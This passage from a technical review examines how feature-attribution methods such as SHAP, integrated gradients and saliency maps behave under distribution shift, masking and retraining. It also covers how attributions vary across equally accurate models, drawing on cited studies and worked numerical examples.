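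A map that highlights branches may also be faithful, because the network may be using them. As a remedy, Li and colleagues trained a network to give consistent maps for the same animal across locations, and its accuracy at new locations rose to 53.0%. This suggests that the original network did rely on the background. *Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts* (2025) instead changes the explanation method, and reports more compact and stable explanations on shifted data. If the network relies on the branches, a steadier map could hide that.

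Other researchers monitor attributions for signs that a model is handling new data differently. New data usually arrive without labels, so the model's operator can't measure its accuracy directly. In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) compute Shapley values for held-out data and for the new data, then train a second classifier to tell the two sets of attributions apart. If this classifier does no better than chance, they conclude that the features interact with the model as before. If it succeeds, its weights indicate which features' scores have changed. A later thesis, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), also applies the idea to LIME.

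This alarm can detect changes that feature-by-feature checks miss. In one test, the model had learned the product of two independent features, which had a correlation of 0.2 in the new data. Separate tests on the two features found no change (p = 0.33 and 0.60), while tests on their Shapley values gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷. However, for an exact product of two independent features with mean zero, each Shapley value is half the output, so an operator watching the model's predictions would have noticed the same change.

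### What shows that reliance changed

Mougan and colleagues also give an example in which the attributions change but the distribution of predictions doesn't. The model is f = x₁ + x₂. In the training data, x₁ lies between 0 and 1 and x₂ between 1 and 2, and in the new data the ranges are swapped. With the training data as the background, the Shapley values are x₁ − 0.5 and x₂ − 1.5, so the average scores go from (0, 0) to (1, −1). The alarm would go off, although the model hasn't changed. If the operator takes the background from the new data instead, the scores become x₁ − 1.5 and x₂ − 0.5, and their averages on the new data are (0, 0) again.

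The same swap does change which feature max(x₁, x₂) depends on, because x₂ is always larger in the training data and x₁ is always larger in the new data. Changing x₁ slightly distinguishes this case from the sum. The change moves the sum by the same amount on old and new data, but it moves the max only on the new data.

A change in a feature's attribution is a reason to test whether the model relies on that feature differently in the new data, but doesn't establish that it does. The analyst should keep the attribution method's background data fixed, compare similar old and new cases, and then change the feature's value in both to see whether the model responds differently. The changed values have to be realistic, or the test will introduce its own distribution shift.

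Two recent proposals do not make this distinction. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) scores an explanation method by 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the distance between its average attributions before and after a small shift in the data. If x₁ rises by 0.1 on average in the model x₁ + x₂, Shapley values correctly change with it and score 0.91, while an explanation that never changes would get the maximum score of 1. *VARSHAP* (2025) treats it as a flaw that a patient's SHAP scores differ between two datasets when the rule for that patient's outcome is the same in both and only the rule for a distant group differs. This criticism is fair if the user wants a local explanation, but SHAP compares each case with the data as a whole, so the change need not be an error.

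A large study of chest X-rays shows why attributions need to be compared between similar cases. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on images from one US hospital and tested them there, at Stanford, and at two hospitals in Hanoi. They measured each heat map's enrichment, the share of attribution inside the chest divided by the share of the image that the chest covers. For the convolutional network, the median enrichment of positive findings hardly changed between hospitals. But the maps became less concentrated on the chest for five of six individual conditions at Stanford and four of ten in Hanoi. The overall median hid these changes because each hospital had a different mix of findings. For the second network, a vision transformer, overall enrichment rose at Stanford, while in Hanoi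 enrichment rose for some conditions and fell for others.

Chapagai and colleagues then asked whether enrichment could identify wrong positive findings. They used the AUROC, which is the probability that a correct finding scores higher than a wrong one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Score (convolutional network) | Training hospital | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment of the heat map | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
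| Distance from the decision threshold | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |

Enrichment was informative only in Hanoi, and even there it did worse than the network's confidence. A concentrated map was a sign of a correct answer in Hanoi but counted as a slight sign of error in a detector fitted at the training hospital, so adding enrichment made the detector worse in Hanoi. Within single conditions, enrichment was close to chance at both sites (medians of 0.51 and 0.53), so much of the reversal probably came from the mix of findings. An engineer who saw only the overall figures could easily conclude that the network had begun to reason differently.

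Attributions can also stay much the same while performance falls. Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, applied a fixed anomaly detector to four successive periods of card transactions. Between 54% and 70% of the 376 features had shifted significantly, but statistical tests detected no change in how the features related to fraud. The top five features' share of attribution fell only from 0.18 to 0.17, while the detector's F1 score fell from 0.27 to 0.20. To test directly whether the detector relied on the five top-ranked features, Ozechi replaced them with their medians from the training period and measured how far the anomaly score moved. This is better evidence of reliance than a stable ranking, but replacing any five unusual values with medians may make a transaction look more ordinary, so the result is most informative when compared with the same replacement on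 other sets of five features.

Some monitoring methods estimate the effect of the data shift instead of comparing attributions. *ShapShift* (2026) divides the change in a fixed model's average prediction among changes in the make-up of the population, such as a larger share of one subgroup among loan applicants. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) checks its scores by reversing the feature shifts and testing whether performance recovers in line with those scores. *FMMO* (2026) combines the stability of explanations with a test for shifted inputs and an estimate of performance, on the grounds that each is inadequate alone.

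### Inputs that only the method creates

An attribution method can cause a shift even if the real data never change. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are equal in all real data, and the model is

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 10\cdot\max(0,\ |x_1 - x_2| - 1)$$

On real data the second term is zero, so f equals x₁. We score each feature by how much the output falls when we set that feature to a baseline of 0. At (1, 1) the output is 1. Removing x₁ gives f(0, 1) = 0 and removing x₂ gives f(1, 0) = 1, so the scores are (1, 0). At (3, 3) the output is 3, but the masked inputs are far enough from the real data to activate the second term. Removing x₁ gives f(0, 3) = 20 and removing x₂ gives f(3, 0) = 23, so the scores are (−17, −20).

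The twin model g = x₁ has the same outputs as f on all real data, and its scores are (1, 0) and (3, 0). The jump in f's scores accurately reflects the function, because f does return 20 and 23 at the masked inputs. But it is misleading about how f behaves on real data, where x₂ never matters and the output is x₁. A Lipschitz bound wouldn't expose the problem, because it has to allow for how steep f is at the masked inputs.

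Other methods give these scores at (3, 3):

| Method | f | Twin model g |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one feature, baseline 0 | (−17, −20) | (3, 0) |
| Input gradient | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Shapley values, baseline (0, 0) | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Conditional Shapley values, data averaging 0 | (1.5, 1.5) | (1.5, 1.5) |

The gradient methods avoid the problem because they evaluate f only at points where x₁ = x₂. The Shapley values with a fixed baseline avoid it only because the values at the two masked inputs happen to cancel. If the second term were 10·max(0, x₁ − x₂ − 1), which penalises a difference in only one direction, the Shapley values would be (13, −10).

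### Retraining after removal

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a ResNet-50 network to 76.68% accuracy on ImageNet, then replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour. The network's accuracy fell to 0.5%, but new networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered images therefore still contained most of the information needed for the task, and the original network failed largely because the inputs were unfamiliar.

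Their test of attribution methods, ROAR (remove and retrain), uses the same procedure. It removes the pixels a method scores highest from every training and test image, then trains new networks. A method does well if the networks' accuracy falls sharply. Input gradients, integrated gradients, a third basic method and ordinary SmoothGrad did no better than a random choice of pixels. Two variants of SmoothGrad did much better. One squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and the other takes their variance.

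Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that retraining produces a different model and that redundant features can hide each other's importance. Both problems affect the twin model g. If we remove x₁ and retrain, the new model can use x₂ with no loss of accuracy, even though g used only x₁.

Their artificial test data have the same problem. Only 4 of 16 features carry information about the answer, but all 16 share a source of noise. A least-squares model will generally give weight to the other 12 features in order to subtract that noise. Removing those 12 makes the original model less accurate, because it uses them, but does little harm after retraining. Hooker and colleagues treat the loss of accuracy without retraining as a false alarm. It is misleading about where the information lies, but it correctly reflects what the original model relies on. *GANMEX* (2020) similarly objects that ROAR indicates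 how well a method finds the key features of the dataset more than those of a particular model.

The retrained network can also use the positions of the removed pixels as clues, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a further bias towards blurry maps. Blurring a finished heat map can't add information about the network, yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. ROAD, a variant of the benchmark, had the same bias. The shape of the removed area also affects the result. On photographs of birds, removing half of each image as scattered random pixels left a retrained accuracy of 71%, while removing half as one random rectangle left 28%. Hooker and colleagues noticed that their two successful methods tended to remove whole objects, so part of that success may come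 from the shape of the maps.

### What the model never learned

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, reject part of the reasoning behind ROAR. They argue that when a single trained model's confidence drops after its input features are replaced, the replacement is clearly the cause. Asking what would have happened if the masked input had been familiar means asking about a different model.

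They object to unfamiliar inputs for another reason. People expect an attribution to reflect what a model learned from its data, but the data don't determine its output on inputs unlike any it has seen. That output depends more on the random starting weights and other choices in training. Suppose we train a language model to judge the sentiment of single words, and explain each judgement by replacing the word with a special masking symbol. Every explanation then depends on the model's output for that symbol, which never appeared in the sentiment data. Similarly, no real example distinguishes the twins f and g, so which one training produces is partly an accident.

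Hase and colleagues propose adding randomly masked copies of the examples, with their original labels, to the training data. This improved accuracy on masked text by up to 22.9 points and reduced accuracy on ordinary text by 0.7 points on average across six datasets. It also changed the results of common tests of explanations. One test removes the words that an explanation selects and measures how much the model's confidence falls. Explanations found by random search scored up to 24 points lower on this test when the training data included masked copies. Hase and colleagues infer that unfamiliar inputs can strongly distort these tests.

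But masked training also changes what the model relies on. In the example, it would teach the model to return 3 for both (3, 0) and (0, 3). The retrained model would behave like max(x₁, x₂) on these inputs, and removing either feature alone at (3, 3) would give scores of (0, 0). This would eliminate the unwanted jump, but the model would no longer use only x₁. Like training a smoother network, this approach can't explain a model already in use.

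For an existing model, the choice of replacement matters. In the same experiments, replacing words with zeros reduced an ordinarily trained model's accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than replacing them with the masking symbol. *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition* (2026) points out that masking can only substitute features, not remove them. When its audio classifiers received partly masked sounds, 41% to 77% of the movement in their outputs was in directions that a single attribution score can't register. *Activation-Deactivation* (2025) avoids masking values altogether, which removes one arbitrary choice but doesn't establish whether the network has learned to work with part of its input missing.

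### True to the model or true to the data

Another solution is to use conditional Shapley values, which fill in missing features with values that match the ones still present. In the example, x₁ = 3 then always comes with x₂ = 3, so the method never evaluates f(3, 0), and the scores in the table are the same for f and g. But x₂ gets half the credit even in g, which does not use it. Marginal Shapley values give an unused feature no credit, but they evaluate the model on impossible combinations of feature values.

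Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that neither version is right in general, because marginal values are true to the model and conditional values are true to the data. In their example, a linear model predicts mortality from four features, which don't include body mass index. Conditional values still give body mass index importance because it correlates with features the model uses. That is a mistake if we want to know what the model computes, but it can help an auditor find out whether a model uses a forbidden characteristic indirectly.

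*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) prefers marginal Shapley values for explaining a refused loan. Its test took a model of loan defaults and set each applicant's features to the average one by one, in the order that each kind of Shapley value recommended. The marginal values' order reduced the predicted risk much more. However, the model was linear in the log odds, the scale used to measure risk. For such a model, a feature's marginal score is exactly the change from setting that feature to its average, so the test could hardly have favoured conditional values. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) objects more broadly that being true to the model separates the model from the setting in which people use it, which makes its effect on real populations harder to assess. For example, an applicant who raises one feature will often change others too.

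Chen and colleagues prefer conditional values for scientific discovery. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group. Conditional values spread the credit across the group and recovered more of the 40 genes. A less sparse model spread the credit without conditional values, so a researcher with this aim could change the model instead of the attribution method.

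The choice also affects stability. For g at (3, 3), the conditional scores are (1.5, 1.5) when the two features are always equal. If the features become independent in new data, the scores change to (3, 0), even though the model, the input and the average of the data stay the same. Someone who wants to describe the data may welcome that change, but it isn't evidence that the model is unstable.

Conditional values can also hide a real danger. If x₁ and x₂ are readings from two sensors and the second one fails and reads 0, then (3, 0) becomes a real input and f returns 23. An engineer responsible for the system would want to know that in advance, and the scores of (−17, −20) are a warning. Filling in realistic values also takes more work. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs "extrapolation, not interpretation", but adds that generating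 realistic ones requires a second model, which someone then has to validate.

### A meaning that fits only one dataset

In the third situation, the model's reliance and the method's masking can both stay the same. Researchers often interpret a neuron by collecting the inputs that activate it most and looking for what they share. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) did this for the language model BERT with about 625,000 sentences from four datasets. Among Quora questions, neuron 221 of the last layer responded most to those about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, its top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In novels, its top sentences described characters taking objects out of pockets and bags.

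This neuron was not unusual, since neurons showed an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets. Two annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 80% of the sets of sentences that activated a neuron most, compared with 14% of randomly drawn sets. But they also agreed on a pattern in 82% of the sets for random directions in the network's activation space, so a clear pattern on one dataset is no evidence that a neuron has a special role.

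Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons for the illusion. The datasets occupy different regions of the activation space, so the sentences furthest along any direction come from a different region in each. Sentences that lie close together also tend to resemble each other, so the top ten sentences are likely to show a pattern wherever they fall. Finally, people are good at finding patterns, though some annotators reported many more than others.

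The same thing can happen with a simple component, such as h = x₁ + x₂. In a dataset where only x₁ varies, h seems to detect x₁, and in one where only x₂ varies, it seems to detect x₂. The component computes the same sum in both datasets, and each label describes only the part of its behaviour that the dataset reveals. A patching score for h could be exact and repeatable even if the label were wrong.

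Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for words that became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. In any single dataset, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, but only 1.9% showed one in all four datasets. That is still far more than chance would produce, so they conclude that some directions do have a consistent meaning across datasets. They recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets.

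Dictionaries of features can fail on new data for a related reason. In *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026), experimenters trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of a small network, then gradually rotated and rescaled the network's inputs. The further they moved the inputs, the worse the fixed autoencoder reconstructed the activations and the less faithful its explanations became. A version that adapted to the new data kept the loss of faithfulness near zero. The network's weights didn't change, so the growing error came from using a dictionary fitted to the old data. Checking the reconstruction error on the new data would have revealed this problem. It wouldn't reveal a wrong label like those for neuron 221, because the labels people give features don't affect how well a dictionary reconstructs activations.

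## When equally accurate models get different attributions

Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, never differ by more than 0.01 in the data. The linear models f = x₁ and g = x₂ then make nearly the same predictions, so their accuracy gives little reason to prefer either. At the input (1.00, 1.01), with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients and Shapley values both give f the scores (1.00, 0) and g the scores (0, 1.01). These scores contain no estimator error and reflect a real difference between the models. If we raise x₁ to 2 and leave x₂ alone, f's output rises from 1.00 to 2, while g's stays at 1.01.

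*The Attribution Impossibility* states the general problem that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are collinear (almost perfectly correlated). A faithful ranking puts x₁ first for f and x₂ first for g, so it changes with the model. A ranking that stays the same for both models must either misdescribe one of them or leave the two features unranked.

Models that fit the same data about equally well form a Rashomon set. The statistician Leo Breiman named the effect after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, define the set as

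$$\mathcal{R}(\mathcal{H},\epsilon) = \{h \in \mathcal{H} : \hat L(h) \le \epsilon\}$$

where 𝓗 is the class of models under consideration, L̂(h) is the average error of model h on the data, and ε is the largest error we are willing to accept. The set therefore depends on the class and the tolerance as well as on the data.

### Same labels, different gradients

Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, prove that a classifier's labels barely constrain its gradients. Their result covers any classifier that labels an input by the sign of a score h(x), and any function g that is bounded, continuous and piecewise differentiable. For each such pair, there is a second classifier that gives every input the same label as the first but has the gradients of g everywhere except in an arbitrarily thin strip along the decision boundary.

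The construction shifts g up by a constant wherever the label is positive and down wherever it is negative, which doesn't change g's slope. For example, let h(x) = x for inputs between −1 and 1, and let g(x) = −x. The new score is 2 − x above 0.01 and −2 − x below −0.01, with a steep line joining the two pieces across the strip between them. Both h and the new score label positive inputs positive and negative inputs negative, but outside the strip h has a slope of 1 and the new score has a slope of −1.

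The theorem holds because a label records only which side of zero the score is on. Two models with the same scores everywhere would have the same gradients. The theorem doesn't show that training would ever produce two models with the same labels but different gradients, so the experiments matter more. Black and colleagues trained 500 networks for each of five tabular datasets, changing only the random starting weights, and another 500 with a single row missing from the training data. They compared input gradients across all 276 pairs of 24 networks. The table gives the average overlap of the top five features.

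| Dataset | Two cases, one network | One case, two seeds | One case, one training row removed | Cases where some pair of seeds disagreed on the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.49 | 57% |
| Seizure | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 6% |
| Warfarin dosing | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 10% |
| Taiwanese Credit | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 8% |
| Adult income | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 9% |

The first column of figures shows how much attributions differ between unrelated cases, which is a useful baseline. In the seizure data, changing the seed altered the top five features about as much as switching to another case did, even though the networks were about 98% accurate and rarely predicted different labels. The German Credit result is less clear-cut because the networks often predicted different labels. Input gradients involve no sampling, so all of these differences come from the networks,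 much as retrained sparse autoencoders actually contain different features.

Black and colleagues propose having several networks vote and abstaining when the majority could be due to chance. With ten networks, two classes and their 5% threshold, at least nine must agree. No two of these ensembles gave conflicting labels in the tests, although they abstained in 29% of cases on German Credit. Averaging the gradients over an ensemble also roughly doubled the agreement between attributions. But the averaged attribution describes the ensemble, not the individual networks. For example, the average of f and g has gradients of (0.5, 0.5), which are wrong for both f and g.

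### Irrelevant changes to training

In *Agree to Disagree*, Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed varied the random seed, the order of the training images and the dropout rate, none of which should have anything to do with the task. They used handwritten digits and about 77,000 chest X-rays that did or didn't show fluid in the lungs, and explained the models with SHAP and integrated gradients.

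To compare two trained models, they gave a simple classifier the attributions from both and had it guess which model each attribution came from. If M is the classifier's accuracy, the consistency of a type of model is

$$C = 1 - \text{average of } 2\,|M - 0.5|$$

over all the pairs. Consistency is 1 if the classifier can only guess, and 0 if it is always right. For SHAP, the chest X-ray networks had a consistency of 33%, which corresponds to guessing the source correctly about 83% of the time. Support vector machines (SVMs), an older type of model, reached 94%. However, the SVMs classified digits, which makes this comparison unfair to neither side in any obvious way but hard to interpret. On the digits, single neural networks scored between 0% and 7%, so the contrast with SVMs is even greater when the data are the same.

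The measure detects whether attributions differ, not by how much. If one model always gave a certain pixel an attribution of 0.500 and another always gave it 0.501, the classifier could tell the models apart every time and the consistency would be 0, even though a doctor would see no difference between the two heat maps.

Watson and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency comes from the models. They found only weak correlations (0.4 and −0.3) between consistency and two measures of explanation quality, and argue that if the explanations are faithful, only the models can be responsible. But a weak correlation doesn't make the explanations faithful, so they are assuming most of what they need to prove. The SVMs are better evidence because training one leads to essentially the same solution whatever the seed, and SHAP then gave nearly indistinguishable attributions. SHAP therefore does not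 create such differences by itself. The digit networks also differed internally, since their final layers were very similar between seeds but their middle layers were not.

### Groups of explanations

If retraining changes the attributions, they might scatter around one typical explanation or fall into separate groups. *EvoXplain* (Bensmail, 2026) tests for groups by training a model many times, averaging the size of each feature's SHAP values over the test cases, and clustering the results. On data from 569 breast tumours, 1,000 logistic regressions formed two well-separated clusters in each of ten train-test splits. Average accuracy was 96% to 98% and nearly the same in both clusters. Bensmail also found two clusters in Florida records of people whom courts had scored with COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending.

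But these logistic regressions had no randomness in their training. The 1,000 runs differed only in regularisation strength, which controls how strongly training penalises large weights and ranged from 0.01 to 100. When Bensmail fixed it at 1, all the runs gave the same explanation. The experiment therefore shows that changing this setting can change the explanation without much effect on accuracy, but not that retraining the same model can.

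The clusters themselves are also doubtful. The weights of a logistic regression change smoothly as the setting changes, so the attributions should lie along a continuous path. Before clustering, the method subtracts the average attribution and scales what remains to length 1. In one dimension, this turns numbers spread evenly from −1 to 1 into −1 and 1, so a continuous spread becomes two perfect groups. Bensmail replies that both clusters span the full range of settings, so they can't be two halves of that range. But with deterministic training, nearly equal settings should give nearly equal models, so either something else varied between the runs or the recorded settings don't match the runs. Random forests do involve random draws, and their explanations formed two partly overlapping regions, but their settings also varied.

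One of Bensmail's results doesn't depend on the clustering. Bensmail compared the predictions of a typical model from each cluster in one of the divisions. For 76 of the 171 test cases, the predicted probabilities differed by more than 0.1, and for one malignant tumour they were 0.72 and 0.04. Models with the same accuracy can thus make very different predictions for individual patients, and we should expect their attributions to differ too. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) describes a harder case, where a tree-based model and a linear model classify a person identically but imply different steps for changing the outcome.

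### Retraining on slightly different data

Companies also retrain models because new data arrive. A bank might tell an applicant that low income was the main reason for a refusal, then update its model so that the credit score matters most. If the applicant has spent a year raising their income, the effort may no longer help. Meyer, Ley and colleagues, in *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*, ask what limits such changes. Let θ₁ be the weights of a network trained on dataset D₁, and θ₂ its weights after further training on D₂. They prove that

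$$\lVert\theta_2-\theta_1\rVert \le \sqrt{\frac{L\,d(D_1,D_2)}{\gamma}} + C$$

and that the average change in the gradient is at most K‖θ₂ − θ₁‖. Here d is the total distance between the datasets when we pair their rows as closely as possible, L is the Lipschitz constant of the first model, γ is the strength of weight decay and C is a small constant. K measures how strongly the gradient responds to the weights. For a network with one hidden layer, its limit rises with the size of the weights and the curvature of the activation function, the same property that makes gradients sensitive to small changes in the input. Apart from C, a shift four times as large doubles the limit on the change in weights, and four times the weight decay halves it.

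The experiments fit this account. Meyer and colleagues trained networks to predict whether a country's life expectancy was above the global median, first on data from before 2012 and then on the full dataset. The table gives the average change in the gradient.

| Network | Continued training | Retrained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no weight decay | 0.201 | 0.295 |
| ReLU, weight decay 0.001 | 0.122 | 0.150 |
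| ReLU, weight decay 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.003 |
| Softplus (β = 5), weight decay 0.001 | 0.070 | 0.076 |

Weight decay also shrinks the gradients, which would reduce these distances even if the ranking of the features changed just as much. But on loan data, more weight decay made the top five features and their signs agree more often, so smaller gradients don't explain all of the benefit.

The proof assumes that training on a given dataset always produces the same weights, which rules out the Rashomon effect by definition. When Meyer and colleagues retrained their models in the experiments, they reused the same starting weights because they knew a new seed would change the attributions. Their results therefore isolate the effect of new data, so a company that also changes the seed should expect larger differences.

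Stability also depended on the attribution method. After networks were retrained on loan data with slight noise added, the plain gradient gave the same top five features with the same signs in only 1% of cases, compared with 90% for SmoothGrad. Retraining had apparently changed the networks' exact slopes but not their broad behaviour around each applicant.

### Measuring the noise within each model

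For any method that samples, part of the difference between two models' attributions is estimator error. Researchers can remove it by running the method several times on each model. Let a and b be the average attributions of the two models over many runs, and let â and b̂ be the results of single runs. If the runs are independent, then

$$\lVert a-b\rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\lVert\hat a-\hat b\rVert^2 - \tfrac12\Big(\mathbb{E}\lVert\hat a-\hat a'\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert\hat b-\hat b'\rVert^2\Big)$$

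where â′ and b̂′ are second runs on the same models. Suppose the average squared distance is 0.10 between the models, 0.06 between reruns on the first and 0.08 between reruns on the second. Only 0.10 − 0.07 = 0.03 is then a difference between the models, and the other 70% is noise. This correction doesn't remove a bias that every run shares.

Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured the noise in sampling-based attributions before they compared models. They trained 100 networks on each of three tabular datasets and 20 on news articles, with the same data in the same order, so that only the starting weights differed. They ran each sampling method ten times on every test case and increased the number of samples until the results settled. On the breast tumour data, the average distance between repeated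 runs of KernelSHAP was about 83,000 with 25 samples, the default in the software they used, and 0.21 with 125. The first distance is probably so large because 25 samples can't determine the scores of 30 features. Some models needed up to twelve times as many samples as others, so a setting that works for one member of a Rashomon set may fail for another.

The attributions still differed widely for most datasets and methods when the comparison used enough samples and included only cases where both networks predicted the same label. The networks' output probabilities were almost indistinguishable. This result is stronger evidence of real differences between models than a comparison with default settings.

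Fixing the attribution method's random seed is a weaker control, because the same random draws can produce different errors in different models. Hwang and colleagues fixed this seed while varying the training seed, and they note that their procedure doesn't isolate every sampling effect.

The test data need to stay fixed too. In one experiment in *The Attribution Impossibility*, 162 feature pairs (37%) had an unstable order when both the model and the test set changed. The number fell to 102 (23%) when all 50 models shared one test set, so more than a third of the apparent instability had come from explaining different cases.

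### Explaining the model or the world

Whether the instability that remains after these controls is a fault depends on the purpose of the explanation, as it does for nudged inputs. Hancox-Li argues that if we only want to know how a particular model works, we should expect different models to have different explanations. But if we want to learn about the world, the differences are a problem, because one model's attribution may reflect an arbitrary choice among many equally good models.

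Hancox-Li's main example comes from Jiayun Dong and Cynthia Rudin, who examined a Rashomon set for the COMPAS recidivism data. The more important race was in a model, the less important criminal history tended to be. Someone who examined only one of these models could correctly report that race hardly matters to it, but would be wrong to conclude that race is unimportant in the data, since an equally accurate model might rely on it heavily.

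Many explanations serve both purposes. A person who asks why a bank refused them credit will probably take the answer as a justification, and Hancox-Li argues that giving a layperson one explanation without mentioning the alternatives misinforms them. An organisation could also search the Rashomon set for the model whose explanation looks best to regulators, which creates a moral hazard. Rudin sees having many good models as an advantage, since experts can choose one that fits what they know without losing accuracy. Hancox-Li accepts this where experts are available and trustworthy, but doubts that their knowledge can usually narrow the choice to a single model.

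### When agreement is evidence

Hancox-Li follows philosophers of science who treat robustness as a sign that a result is real. If several independent methods reach the same result, it can be wrong only if they are all wrong. For example, if each of five models has a 20% chance of pointing to a false pattern and their errors are independent, the chance that all five do so is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%.

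Models trained on the same data don't have independent errors. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the data contain a misleading pattern that every model will learn, and that each model otherwise has an 11% chance of being wrong. Each model is then wrong about 20% of the time, but the chance that five such models are all wrong is just over 10%, and even a thousand models would not bring it below 10%. Hancox-Li mentions the problem in a footnote and leaves for future work the question of how far the models in a Rashomon set count as independent.

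Watson and colleagues describe such a case, in which networks for diagnosing pneumonia learned to detect a metal token that radiologists had placed on the X-ray. The token revealed the hospital, and some hospitals had more pneumonia cases. Retraining on the same images could produce many accurate networks that all rely on the token. Their agreement would be good evidence that the token predicts pneumonia in those images, but no evidence that it is related to the disease itself.

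Agreement within a Rashomon set therefore supports claims about the data more than claims about the world. When the models agree on a pattern, it is less likely to be an accident of one training run. To learn about the disease, researchers would need models with different weaknesses, such as models trained on data from hospitals that don't use the token. Comparing different types of model also helps, since models of one type may agree only because they share the same limitations.

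### Reporting only what all good models agree on

Laberge and colleagues propose telling users only what holds for every model in the Rashomon set. They first keep the features whose attribution has the same sign in every model, then rank feature i above feature j only if |φᵢ| is at least as large as |φⱼ| in every model. This produces a partial order, in which some pairs of features have no ranking.

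In Laberge and colleagues' first example, five networks learned a function that treats x₁ and x₂ symmetrically, and the explained input had equal values for the two. Four networks ranked x₂ above x₁, as did the average attribution, at 4.65 to 3.90. The fifth network, which was the second most accurate, reversed the order. All five ranked both features above x₃, but the sign of the attribution for x₄, which had no effect on the true function, varied between networks. The partial order therefore puts x₁ and x₂ above x₃, leaves them unranked against each other and omits x₄.

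For linear models with squared error, they can check the whole Rashomon set without training every model in it. Let ω̂ be the best-fitting weights and L̂ their error. Any weighted sum aᵀω of the weights then ranges over

$$a^{\top}\hat\omega \;\pm\; \sqrt{\epsilon-\hat L}\;\sqrt{a^{\top}A^{-1}a}$$

where A contains the average products of the features. Take two standardised features with best-fitting weights of 2 and 1, and accept an extra squared error of 0.01. At the input (1, 1), with an average background, the attributions equal the weights. If the features are uncorrelated, the difference between the weights lies between 0.86 and 1.14, so every good model ranks x₁ first. If their correlation is 0.99, the difference lies between −0.41 and 2.41. Both weights stay positive in every good model, but there is no agreed order.

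Laberge and colleagues also applied the method to two men in the COMPAS data. A 22-year-old Black man with no prior offences had a score of 6, and a 54-year-old white man with three prior offences had a score of 3. They trained models to reproduce COMPAS scores and attributed the difference between the two men. In the best-fitting model, race raised the younger man's score. Among models whose training loss was up to 2% higher, some gave race a negative attribution, but in all of them age raised his score and had the largest attribution. They note that this doesn't establish how COMPAS works, because their models used seven features and COMPAS uses 137. COMPAS may rely on race even if accurate imitations of it don't.

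The method so far covers linear and additive models, kernel ridge regression and random forests, but not neural networks, whose Rashomon sets may be too large to estimate. Choosing the tolerance also requires judgement, and raising it can only remove statements. One dissenting model out of 1,000 is enough to remove a statement. Laberge and colleagues defend this strictness partly because majority votes can be circular. If three models rank three features as A, B, C, then B, C, A, then C, A, B, a majority puts A above B, B above C, and C above A.

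Even perfect agreement among the models can't correct a bias they all share, and relying on consensus can hide facts about the model in use. For f = x₁ and g = x₂, the consensus doesn't rank the two features. That is the right answer for a researcher studying the data, but an applicant f rejected needs to know that x₁ decided the outcome.

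## Tests that can separate model from method

An applicant rejected by a bank's model needs an attribution that is right for that model. If a slightly different application would have led to a different attribution, the bank has to find out why before it relies on either. Several tests can narrow down the cause, and it makes sense to run them roughly in order of effort. The easiest need only the software that produced the scores, while the hardest involve building or training other models.

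### Repeating and refining the calculation

Start by running the method several times on each unchanged input, with a new random seed each time. If a feature's score has a standard deviation of s across reruns, and we average k runs on each of two inputs, the difference between the averages has a standard error of

$$s\sqrt{\frac{2}{k}}$$

Suppose the score is 0.60 at one input and 0.45 at the other, and s is 0.10. With one run on each input, the standard error of the difference is 0.14, so the difference could easily be noise. With ten runs on each input, the standard error falls to 0.045, so if the averages still differ by 0.15, noise is a very unlikely explanation.

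Reruns can't reveal an error that every run shares, so the next step is to compute the scores exactly. For Shapley values with a fixed baseline, ten features require 2¹⁰ = 1,024 model evaluations, which is usually practical, but 20 features require about a million. If an exact calculation would take too long, the analyst can quadruple the number of samples, which should halve the random noise. A score that keeps drifting in one direction as the sample grows is biased. For integrated gradients, the scores must sum to f(x) − f(x′), and if they don't, the calculation needs more points along the path.

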